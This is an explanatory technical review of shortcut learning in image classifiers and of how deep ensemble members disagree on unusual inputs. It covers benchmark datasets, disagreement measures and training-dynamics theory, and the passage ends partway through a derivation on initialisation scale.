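# Shortcut learning and disagreement among deep ensemble members on out-of-distribution inputs

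## Shortcuts, deep ensembles and how disagreement is measured

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the correct label in the training data, such as the grass behind a cow. Its accuracy then drops on images where the feature and the label don't appear together. A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same data and used together. Its members usually differ only in their random seeds. They often disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and engineers can treat that disagreement as a warning. The warning fails if every member has learned the same shortcut. Researchers have used theory, small controlled experiments and large collections of photographs to study when members share a shortcut and when they learn different features.

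### Shortcuts and core features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small, fully connected network to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images that followed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the label, as expected from a rule that uses only location.

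Location is the shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions. Many papers call this a spurious feature. Shape is the core feature because it predicts the label both in the training data and under the conditions of use. A star in the top left is a conflict image, in which the two features point to different labels. The network's answer on a conflict image shows which feature it relied on. Geirhos and colleagues give a photographic example, a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant.

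An ordinary test set cannot show whether a network uses the shape rule or the location rule. Researchers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so both come from the same distribution. The two rules give the same answer on every image from this distribution, so their test scores are identical however large the test set is. A network could also pass the test by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Telling the three rules apart requires a different sort of image. The counting rule fails when the size of the objects varies, and the location rule fails when their position varies.

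Shortcuts in photographs are rarely perfect, so a test set usually contains a few conflict images, but they hardly change the average score. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the images, a rule that uses only the background scores 95%. To notice the problem, someone has to score the conflict images separately.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no settled formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a strict one, in which the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. This excludes the moons and stars, because shape alone determines the label there and location adds nothing. The looser definition above covers both situations. When the shortcut adds information, a network that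 uses it is fitting the training data as well as it can, but when the core feature would have been enough, the preference for the shortcut needs another explanation.

### Three kinds of unusual input

Strictly, an input is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. In practice, people use the label for quite different situations, and often apply it to rare but ordinary images as well.

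An atypical image may come from the training distribution but is rare or unusual within it. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, mention the penguin as an atypical bird. They score the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y),$$

so the score is high when the image is improbable even under the class $y$ that suits it best. Networks in their experiments were less accurate on atypical inputs and also more overconfident.

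Second, an input can combine familiar features in a new way. The star in the top left is an example, because the training set includes stars and objects in the top left, but no stars in the top left. Whether a conflict image is new in this sense depends on the training data. If the training set included a few stars in the top left, the same image would only be atypical.

Finally, an image may contain none of the features that the network learned to use. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* shows a digit classifier given an image of a shoe. The classifier can only choose among digits, and it may report a "2" with full confidence. Little in the training data constrains its output on such an image. Geirhos and colleagues would not accept the image in a good test of generalisation, because it has no intended solution, but it is suitable for testing whether an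 ensemble gives a warning.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift. In correlation shift, features occur in both the training and the test data, but their relationship to the label changes. In diversity shift, features occur in only one of the two. The paper estimates both on a scale from 0 to 1 and finds that one kind or the other dominates in most existing OOD datasets. Correlation shift is close to the case of new combinations. Diversity shift is a poorer match for the shoe, because Ye and colleagues assume that the core feature is present in both training and test data. For example, a network trained on photographs of dogs and tested on cartoons of dogs faces diversity shift, but both sets of images show dogs.

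### Three datasets

Colored-MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA recur throughout this literature. Experimenters deliberately added the shortcuts in Colored-MNIST and Waterbirds and know how strong they are, whereas the shortcut in CelebA was already in the photographs.

Colored-MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green. In the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes, the network must separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The core feature is digit shape and the shortcut is colour. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Networks with standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Their test accuracy was close to the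 10% that a rule based on colour alone would score, so colour clearly dominated their predictions. Networks that saw the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test set.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The 4,795 training images therefore include few conflict images, which *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists as 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

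CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, which is the core feature, and the shortcut is the person's gender. According to the counts in *Mind the GAP*, about 2% of the men in the training set are blond, against 24% of the women. Being a man therefore strongly predicts "not blond", but "not blond" is also the more likely label for women. The clear conflict images are those of blond men, which make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The test set has only 180, so accuracy on this group has a margin of error of several percentage points.

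Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network, ResNet50, on both datasets. They divided the images into four groups, one for each pairing of label and shortcut, and compared average accuracy with accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |

The Waterbirds average is weighted by the group sizes in the training data, so 97.3% is roughly what the network's accuracy would have been on an ordinary test. A network that used only the background would get every conflict image wrong. This one got 60.0% right even in its worst group, so it must have used the bird as well and relied on the shortcut only in part.

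In Colored-MNIST, unlike the other two datasets, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so any method that only minimises training error will tend to prefer colour. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, and the background is a weaker guide. A result on one of these datasets may therefore not carry over to the other.

### How a deep ensemble is built

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the standard method for building a deep ensemble. The ensemble consists of several copies of one architecture, five by default. Each copy starts from its own random weights and trains independently on the full training set, with the examples in its own random order. At test time, the ensemble averages the probabilities that its members assign to each class.

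Older ensemble methods trained each member on a different random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. The samples are drawn with replacement, so each contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Training members with different random seeds varies them enough without resampling. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that randomness in training contributes more to an ensemble's uncertainty than variation in the data sample.

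Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied the sources of randomness in training one at a time, with 100 training runs for each, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Pairs of networks gave different labels on 10.7% of the test images when only the initial weights differed, 10.6% when only the order of the data differed, and 10.7% when everything varied together. The researchers then changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and training amplified this change into roughly as much variation as any other source produced.

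*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) identifies the order of the data as the main source of disagreement and finds that the initial weights add very little once that order is fixed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds that data order and initial weights affect accuracy on OOD inputs about equally, while neither affects accuracy on inputs like the training data. Their relative importance probably depends on the training set-up. The finding that they affect only OOD accuracy matters more for shortcuts, because it means that networks with the same test score can behave differently on OOD inputs.

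Ensemble members differ in the random draw of their initial weights. They normally share the same initialisation scale, which is the typical size of those weights. This scale helps determine whether training is in a "lazy" regime, where internal features barely change, or a "rich" one, where they change substantially.

### Disagreement rate and mutual information

The simplest measure of disagreement is the one in the CIFAR-10 figures above. For two members $i$ and $j$ with predicted labels $h_i(x)$ and $h_j(x)$, the disagreement rate is

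$$D_{ij} = P\big(h_i(x) \neq h_j(x)\big),$$

the share of inputs on which the labels differ. For a larger ensemble, researchers average it over all pairs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it simple and interpretable, and note that it treats all disagreements equally, whether or not they improve the ensemble.

The disagreement rate also implies that members share a good part of their errors, even on ordinary test images. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 90% accurate and disagreed on 10.7% of the images. Two networks disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong, so this happened on at most 10.7% of the images. Since each network was wrong on about 10%, both must have been wrong together on at least 4.6%, compared with about 1% if their mistakes were independent.

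The disagreement rate ignores confidence, which mutual information takes into account. It rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a prediction $p$ gives probability $p_c$ to class $c$, its entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, mutual information is

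$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

This measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, also write it as the average divergence of the members' predictions from the average prediction, so it grows as the members' predictions differ more.

If three ensemble members are each certain of a different one of three classes, their average prediction is one third for every class, with an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats (using natural logarithms). Each member's own prediction has entropy 0, so the mutual information is 1.10 nats. If all three members instead predict one third for every class, the average prediction is the same, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the average alone. But each member's prediction now has an entropy of 1.10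 nats, so the mutual information is 0.

| Predictions of the three members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Pairs with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each certain of a different class | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 3 of 3 |
| All uniform | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | none defined (ties) |
| Two certain of A, one certain of B | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 2 of 3 |
| All certain of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
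| Each gives 1/2 to a different class and 1/4 to the other two | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 |

In the third row, the average prediction is two thirds for A and one third for B, which gives an entropy of 0.64. The fourth row is what an ensemble produces when every member follows the same shortcut with full confidence, so mutual information is 0 whether A is right or wrong. In the last row, every pair of members disagrees about the label, but mutual information is close to 0 because every member is very unsure. Two studies of the same ensemble could therefore report strong or weak disagreement depending on the measure they use. Researchers also dispute whether mutual information captures a lack of knowledge.

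Mutual information also depends on the size of the ensemble, because it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or the logarithm of the number of classes. With ten classes, two members can reach at most 0.69, whereas ten members can reach 2.30. Wimmer and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of classes to get a scale from 0 to 1, but this does not remove the effect of ensemble size entirely. For example, five members cannot split evenly among three classes, so the highest value they can reach on this scale is 0.96.

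## Theory: why gradient descent favours the shortcut

Networks trained on Waterbirds rely partly on the background, although the bird alone would be enough to fit the training photographs. One explanation is that gradient descent removes some kinds of error much sooner than others, and the errors that a shortcut can fix tend to go first. Other explanations involve the loss function, or penalties that keep a network's weights small. All these explanations come from models far simpler than an image classifier.

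### The tangent kernel

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the training error. An adjustment for one image also changes the output for others, and the tangent kernel measures by how much. For a network with output $f(x)$, it is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

A training step of size $\eta$ on the loss $\ell$ at $x'$ changes the output at $x$ by about $-\eta\, K(x,x')\, \partial \ell / \partial f(x')$, where the kernel $K(x,x')$ is the inner product of the gradients of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ with respect to the weights. In a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is the image itself, so the kernel is $x \cdot x'$. Two photographs with the same bright water behind different birds have a large inner product, so a step on one causes a large change in the output for the other.

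Over a whole training set, the kernel is a matrix with one row and one column per image. Each of its eigenvectors $v_i$ is a pattern that assigns a number to every training image. If the network's remaining errors follow one of these patterns, a training step shrinks them without changing the pattern, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets the rate. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, write this as

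$$\langle v_i, Y - f_t \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t} \langle v_i, Y \rangle,$$

where $Y$ holds the labels and $f_t$ the network's outputs at time $t$. The formula assumes squared error, outputs that start at zero and a kernel that stays fixed.

Suppose the first eigenvector's eigenvalue is ten times the second's. When training has cut the error along the first eigenvector to 1% of its initial size, the error along the second is still 63% of its initial size. If the first eigenvector separates water backgrounds from land backgrounds and the second separates waterbirds from landbirds, a network that stops training at this point relies mostly on the background.

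In practice the kernel changes as a network learns new features. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, who introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), proved that it stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers, which is the lazy regime. In that limit it also doesn't depend on the random initial weights, so every member of a deep ensemble has the same fast and slow patterns.

### Large clusters have large eigenvalues

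Lim and colleagues work out which patterns have large eigenvalues for a linear network whose inputs form Gaussian clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. In a dataset with a shortcut, most inputs belong to clusters where the shortcut matches the label, such as waterbirds on water, and the clusters of conflict images have small $\pi_k$.

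The patterns are then projections of the input onto fixed directions $v$, with eigenvalues

$$\lambda = \sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2 + a, \qquad \text{where} \quad \Big(\sum_k \pi_k \mu_k \mu_k^\top\Big) v = a v.$$

The first term, the scatter within clusters, is the same for every direction. The second term is larger for directions that point towards clusters with a large share of the data or a mean with a large norm.

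For example, if two clusters have orthogonal means of length 1, shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and a variance of 0.25, the eigenvalues are 1.15 and 0.35. When the error along the large cluster's direction has fallen to 1%, the error along the small cluster's direction is still about 25%.

This head start would matter little if the network weighted both directions equally by the end of training. For squared error and orthogonal means, the size of the final weight on cluster $k$'s direction is

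$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}.$$

In the example, the weights are 0.9/1.15 = 0.78 and 0.1/0.35 = 0.29. If the clusters have opposite labels, an input that is the sum of the two means gets an output of about 0.5 in favour of the larger cluster's label.

The weights differ because of the scatter. Along the small cluster's direction, scatter accounts for 0.25 of the 0.35 in the denominator, so a large weight there would mostly amplify noise. As the variance approaches zero, both weights approach 1 and the combined input produces a tie. The eigenvalues approach 0.9 and 0.1, so the gap in learning speed widens while the gap in final weight closes. A feature the network learns first therefore need not dominate once training has converged. Lim and colleagues saw the same dependence on variance in a small nonlinear network, whose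 decision boundary shifted with the cluster shares only when the clusters were spread out.

Orthogonal clusters leave out the hard part of Waterbirds, where a landbird on water looks much like a waterbird on water. The more general version of the formula covers this case. Let the background have the value +2 or −2 and the bird +1 or −1, and let their signs match in 95% of the images. The trained model's output is then the sum of a background part and a bird part, which oppose each other on a conflict image:

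| Variance within clusters | Background part | Bird part | Output on a conflict image, in favour of the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.15 |

The model ignores the background when there is no scatter. Scatter makes the bird's value a less precise predictor of the label, so using the background as well reduces the squared error. At a variance of 0.25, the bird alone would classify 98% of the inputs correctly and the background alone 95%, yet the model gives them almost equal influence. At a variance of 0.5, it misclassifies the typical conflict image. In this model, a shortcut still has influence at the end of training only if it adds some information about the label.

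### Margin maximisation as a rival cause

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study the case in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so the shortcut adds no information. They trace the preference for the shortcut to margins. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the margin of an example is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with confidence. Training usually minimises cross-entropy loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, which never reaches zero. The weights of a linear model that can separate the classes therefore keep growing. Their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

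The inputs in their experiment have 300 coordinates. One is the core feature, which equals the label. Another is the shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The rest are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on those examples, but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the core feature would have reached 100% on both.

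Because the shortcut's values are large, a small weight on it gives most of the examples a comfortable margin. The model can fit the remaining hundred or so by memorising their noise, adding a little weight in the direction of each one's random coordinates. In many dimensions these directions are nearly orthogonal, so memorising one example hardly affects the model's output on the others. The resulting weight vector can be shorter than one that relies on the core feature.

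Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if conflict examples make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut's values are large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. But if the examples outnumber the coordinates, a model with the same margin on every example must use only the core coordinate. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, and these reduced shortcut use on several vision and language tasks.

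Cross-entropy also slows the learning of the core feature. An example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given most examples a large margin, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

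*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, for two interacting features in a network with a fixed kernel, the network's final response to the weaker feature shrinks as the dominant one gets stronger. In one demonstration, shifting the training points slightly made two classes separable by a straight line with a narrow margin. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, although it had used both before the shift. Squared error with a fixed kernel doesn't cause starvation, because the error along each eigenvector decays independently.

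Lim and colleagues dispute that margin maximisation is the only major cause. They analyse a remedy from *Gradient Starvation* that adds a penalty on large outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$, to the cross-entropy loss. When the penalty is very strong, the outputs are small and the cross-entropy term is nearly a straight line in $f$. Up to a constant, the total loss is then

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(f(x) - \frac{y}{2\lambda}\Big)^2,$$

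which is squared error with scaled-down labels. The weights shrink, but their proportions are the same as under squared error, where the model in the table above still uses the background. The shortcut survives although nothing in the loss is pushing margins up.

The two results are compatible because they concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core coordinate equals the label exactly, so equal margins are possible and lead to the core feature. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, scatter rules this out. Shortcut learning can result from margin maximisation when the core feature is exact, or from scatter without margin maximisation. Photographs may be closer to the second case, because a network has to recover the bird from pixels that vary with pose and lighting.

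### A shortcut that competes with a nonlinear core feature

The kernel results apply to networks with fixed features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network whose features change during training. An input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining values are noise. A linear function can use the shortcut but cannot compute the XOR.

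The network has two layers, both trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss with a fresh batch of examples at each step. The theorem assumes small initial weights, a sufficiently wide network, large batches and a share of conflict examples that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. After a number of steps that would be enough to learn the XOR without the shortcut, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to 0% on conflict examples.

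Training goes through three phases, where $\eta$ is again the step size:

| Phase | Approximate number of steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\,\eta$ | Each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight |
| Ib | $\log\log d\,/\,\eta$ | The shortcut weights grow exponentially, until the shortcut determines almost every prediction |
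| II | Most of the training run | The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the core feature hardly grows at all |

In phase Ib, the weights for both features can grow by a similar percentage per step. The shortcut gets ahead because it also receives a direct push about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the core feature's. The suppression starts in phase II and resembles gradient starvation. The shortcut has by then given most examples large margins, and the growth of the core feature falls exponentially as those margins increase. Conflict examples still pull towards the XOR, but they are too few to matter.

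The theorem holds for almost every random draw of the initial weights. Nearly all members of an ensemble trained this way would therefore follow the shortcut and give the same wrong answer on conflict inputs.

Waterbirds has a fixed 5% share of conflict images, which the theorem doesn't cover. LaBonte and Muthukumar give a simplified analysis of a single hidden unit for this situation. The shortcut stops growing once the typical margin reaches $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, or 2.2 when 10% of the examples conflict. The core feature then grows at a rate of

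$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The rate is 0.40 with 10% conflict examples and 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature emerges more than four times as slowly in the second case. In simulations with a large enough share of conflict examples, some hidden units learned the XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut. A network that has learned the core feature may therefore still contain the shortcut.

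The network trains on fresh batches and never sees an example twice, so it cannot memorise the conflict examples as the linear model of Puli and colleagues does. The proof also depends on small initial weights, and a different initialisation scale can change the order of learning.

### Regularisation, simplicity and over-parameterisation

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the effect of a penalty on large weights in linear models. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue water behind it. The label depends only on the core part, apart from random noise. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

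Plain linear regression, with more examples than coordinates, gives the shortcut zero weight on average. Adding a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, makes the model use the shortcut, because dividing the weight between two correlated features lowers that sum. For instance, if one core and one shortcut coordinate have a correlation of 0.9, an effective penalty of 0.1 moves the core weight from 1 to 0.725 and the shortcut weight from 0 to 0.225. The scatter in the clusters of Lim and colleagues has much the same effect, because it adds a constant to the variance along every direction, as the penalty does. Very strong penalties reduce reliance on the shortcut again, but only by shrinking the whole output.

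The penalty also creates a trade-off between loss on ordinary test data and shortcut use. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core coordinates, the penalty that minimises this loss lies in a range where shortcut use is positive and still increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on such data therefore produces a model that relies on the shortcut to some extent.

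This analysis gives a precise meaning to the common claim that networks prefer shortcuts because they are simple. A shortcut is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as with a uniform blue background, so that the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is high. When Bombari and Mondelli spread the background variation in 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks more evenly across directions, the models relied on the backgrounds less. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* links this idea to the tangent kernel. Under certain conditions, the leading eigenvectors of an approximate kernel for a two-layer network lie close to those of the data, so the network learns a shortcut early if that shortcut dominates the variation in the images.

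Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define a rule's simplicity by the length of its description. A complex core feature takes longer to describe than a shortcut, and the extra length is justified only if the feature predicts enough labels better. They predict that networks will move from shortcuts to core features as the training set grows, and networks did so on a partly synthetic benchmark. If they are right, a network's reliance on a shortcut depends on the amount of data as well as on the features.

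Large neural networks use shortcuts even without an explicit penalty, unlike plain linear regression. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a "random features" model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose second layer is trained. When this network has many more units than training examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with a ridge penalty. The size of this implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the units are. With 2,000 training examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for a common type of unit, and the model relied on the shortcut. For a more nearly linear type, the penalty was about 0.005 and reliance on the shortcut was close to zero.

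### Checking the theory on image classifiers

None of these proofs covers a deep network trained on photographs. Lim and colleagues and Puli and colleagues prove their results for linear models, and the random features model has only one trained layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar let the features change, but in a two-layer network with binary inputs, one core feature and one shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* assume part of the result by giving core and shortcut features separate parts of the network from the outset. The XOR simulations lend this assumption some support, since separate groups of units formed there without it.

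Lim and colleagues tested the eigenvalue account on ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet50, pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They computed the kernel on 500 training images and measured the "availability" of a set of labels, which is how closely the labels match the kernel's leading eigenvectors. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labels that follow the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels.

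This is fairly weak evidence. The researchers chose the shortcut labels after looking at the network's test predictions, so the close fit between them is unsurprising. On Waterbirds with cross-entropy loss, the average difference in availability was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs. The difference was much clearer for a small network on Colored-MNIST, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013.

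Availability also failed to predict the shortcut in one experiment. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained ResNet-18 from random weights. The network first learned to call every image a landbird, the more common label, and this shortcut hid the background shortcut from the availability measure. Labels based on the background had lower availability than the true labels throughout training, yet the final predictions were closer to the background labels.

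Their last test trained ResNet-18 on photographs of dogs and cats, with the animal's colour as the shortcut. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights. After pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, it relied more on the animal itself, and the true labels had higher availability than the colour labels. The network's starting weights, as well as the data, therefore determine which feature is easier to learn.

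## Theory: how initialisation scale changes the order of learning

The kernel formulas in the previous section assume that a network's features stay fixed during training. The initialisation scale largely determines whether they do. A large scale leads to the lazy regime, where the formulas hold. A small scale leads to the rich regime, where features change and the network tends to learn the strongest feature well before the others. If that feature is a shortcut, the network relies almost entirely on it early in training. Scale can also affect the final solution, but only if several solutions fit the training data.

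### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training by comparing a network with a simplified copy of itself. For a network $f(w, x)$ with initial weights $w_0$, the linearised model is

$$\bar f(w, x) = f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

The linearised model is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input image, and its tangent kernel never changes. The network always follows nearly the same path as this model at the start of training. Training is lazy if the two stay close throughout.

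A large initialisation scale keeps the linearised model close to the network because the weights hardly need to move. Suppose a network has one weight and its output is $w^2/2$, so the gradient is $w$. Starting from $w = 10$, the weight has to grow by only 0.1 to raise the output by 1, and the gradient changes by 1%. Starting from $w = 0.1$, the same increase in output takes the weight to 1.42, and the gradient grows 14-fold. The linearised model treats the gradient as constant, so it is accurate only when the initial weight is large.

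For squared error, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when

$$\lVert f(w_0) - y \rVert \, \frac{\lVert D^2 f(w_0) \rVert}{\lVert D f(w_0) \rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where $y$ holds the labels, $Df$ is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights and $D^2 f$ is the second derivative. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so the fraction shrinks as $1/\alpha$. The initial error must not grow at the same time. To prevent this, experimenters can pair each hidden unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, so that the initial outputs cancel. Larger weights have the same effect as a larger output multiplier in many networks, including those built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, without constant terms. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by eight.

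Width matters too, since infinitely wide networks with the usual scaling are lazy. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, explains how a wide network can still learn features. A hidden layer with $n$ units produces a vector of length about $\sqrt n$. In a lazy network, a training step moves this vector by an amount that doesn't grow with $n$, which is negligible in a wide layer. In a fully rich network, the movement is proportional to $\sqrt n$. The initial outputs must then be only about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, because otherwise such large feature changes would make the output explode.

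Practical image classifiers are not fully lazy. When Chizat and colleagues trained linearised versions of two wide networks on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 61.7% for VGG-11 and 56.7% for a ResNet, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% under standard training. Part of the gap comes from underfitting, since the linearised networks fitted only 61% and 55% of the training images.

### Two features in a quadratic model

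George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, use a model simple enough to solve exactly in both regimes. The output is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features, and each feature's strength is $\theta = w^2/2$, where $w$ is a trainable weight. Let $\theta^*$ be the strength that fits the labels best and $\mu$ the sum of the feature's squared values over the training set. The squared error due to this feature is then $\frac{\mu}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, and gradient descent with small steps changes the weight at the rate

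$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \mu(\theta^* - \theta)\,w.$$

Since $d\theta/dt = w\,dw/dt$ and $w^2 = 2\theta$, the strength obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\mu\theta(\theta^* - \theta).$$

The extra factor $\theta$ means that a weak feature grows slowly at first and then accelerates. Starting from $\theta_0$, it follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\theta(t) = \frac{\theta^*}{1 + (\theta^*/\theta_0 - 1)\,e^{-2\mu\theta^* t}}.$$

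In the linearised model, the gradient keeps its initial value, so $w_0^2 = 2\theta_0$ replaces $w^2$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\mu\theta_0(\theta^* - \theta).$$

The error now decays exponentially at the fixed rate $2\mu\theta_0$, whatever the target. (George and colleagues print this rate as $\mu\theta_0$, but the factor of 2 follows from their definitions.)

Suppose $\mu = 1$ for both features, the shortcut's target is 2, and the core feature's target is 1. The table shows how much of the core feature the model has learned when the shortcut reaches half its target.

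| Model | Starting strength | Time for the shortcut to reach half its target | Core feature at that time, as a share of its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.001 | 1.90 | 4% |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 0.74 | 33% |
| Linearised | 0.001 | 346 | 50% |
| Linearised | 0.1 | 3.2 | 53% |

The linearised model learns both features together. The figure in the last row is slightly above 50% only because the starting strength is a larger fraction of the core feature's target. In the quadratic model, the shortcut's lead grows as the starting strength falls. For small $\theta_0$, the core feature's share is about $\sqrt{2\theta_0}$, so a starting strength a hundred times smaller leaves the core feature with a tenth of the progress. As $\theta_0$ approaches zero, the model learns the features strictly one after another.

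The two regimes can also learn features in opposite orders. A lazy model's learning speed for a feature depends on $\mu$, so it first learns the features that vary most, as the eigenvalues determined the order in the previous section. A rich model's learning speed depends on $\mu\theta^*$, which measures how strongly the feature is associated with the labels. If feature A has $\mu = 4$ and a target of 0.25, and feature B has $\mu = 1$ and a target of 2, the lazy model learns A four times as fast as B. The rich model, starting from a strength of 0.001 for each feature, gets halfway to its target for B at time 1.9 and for A at time 2.8.

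The starting strength in this model cannot be very large, because it would exceed the targets. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, avoid this limitation by giving each feature two weights and setting its strength to $w_+^2 - w_-^2$. Both weights start at $\alpha$, so the initial output is zero at any scale. Their product stays at $\alpha^2$ during training, which leads to

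$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 4\mu\sqrt{\theta^2 + 4\alpha^4}\,(\theta^* - \theta).$$
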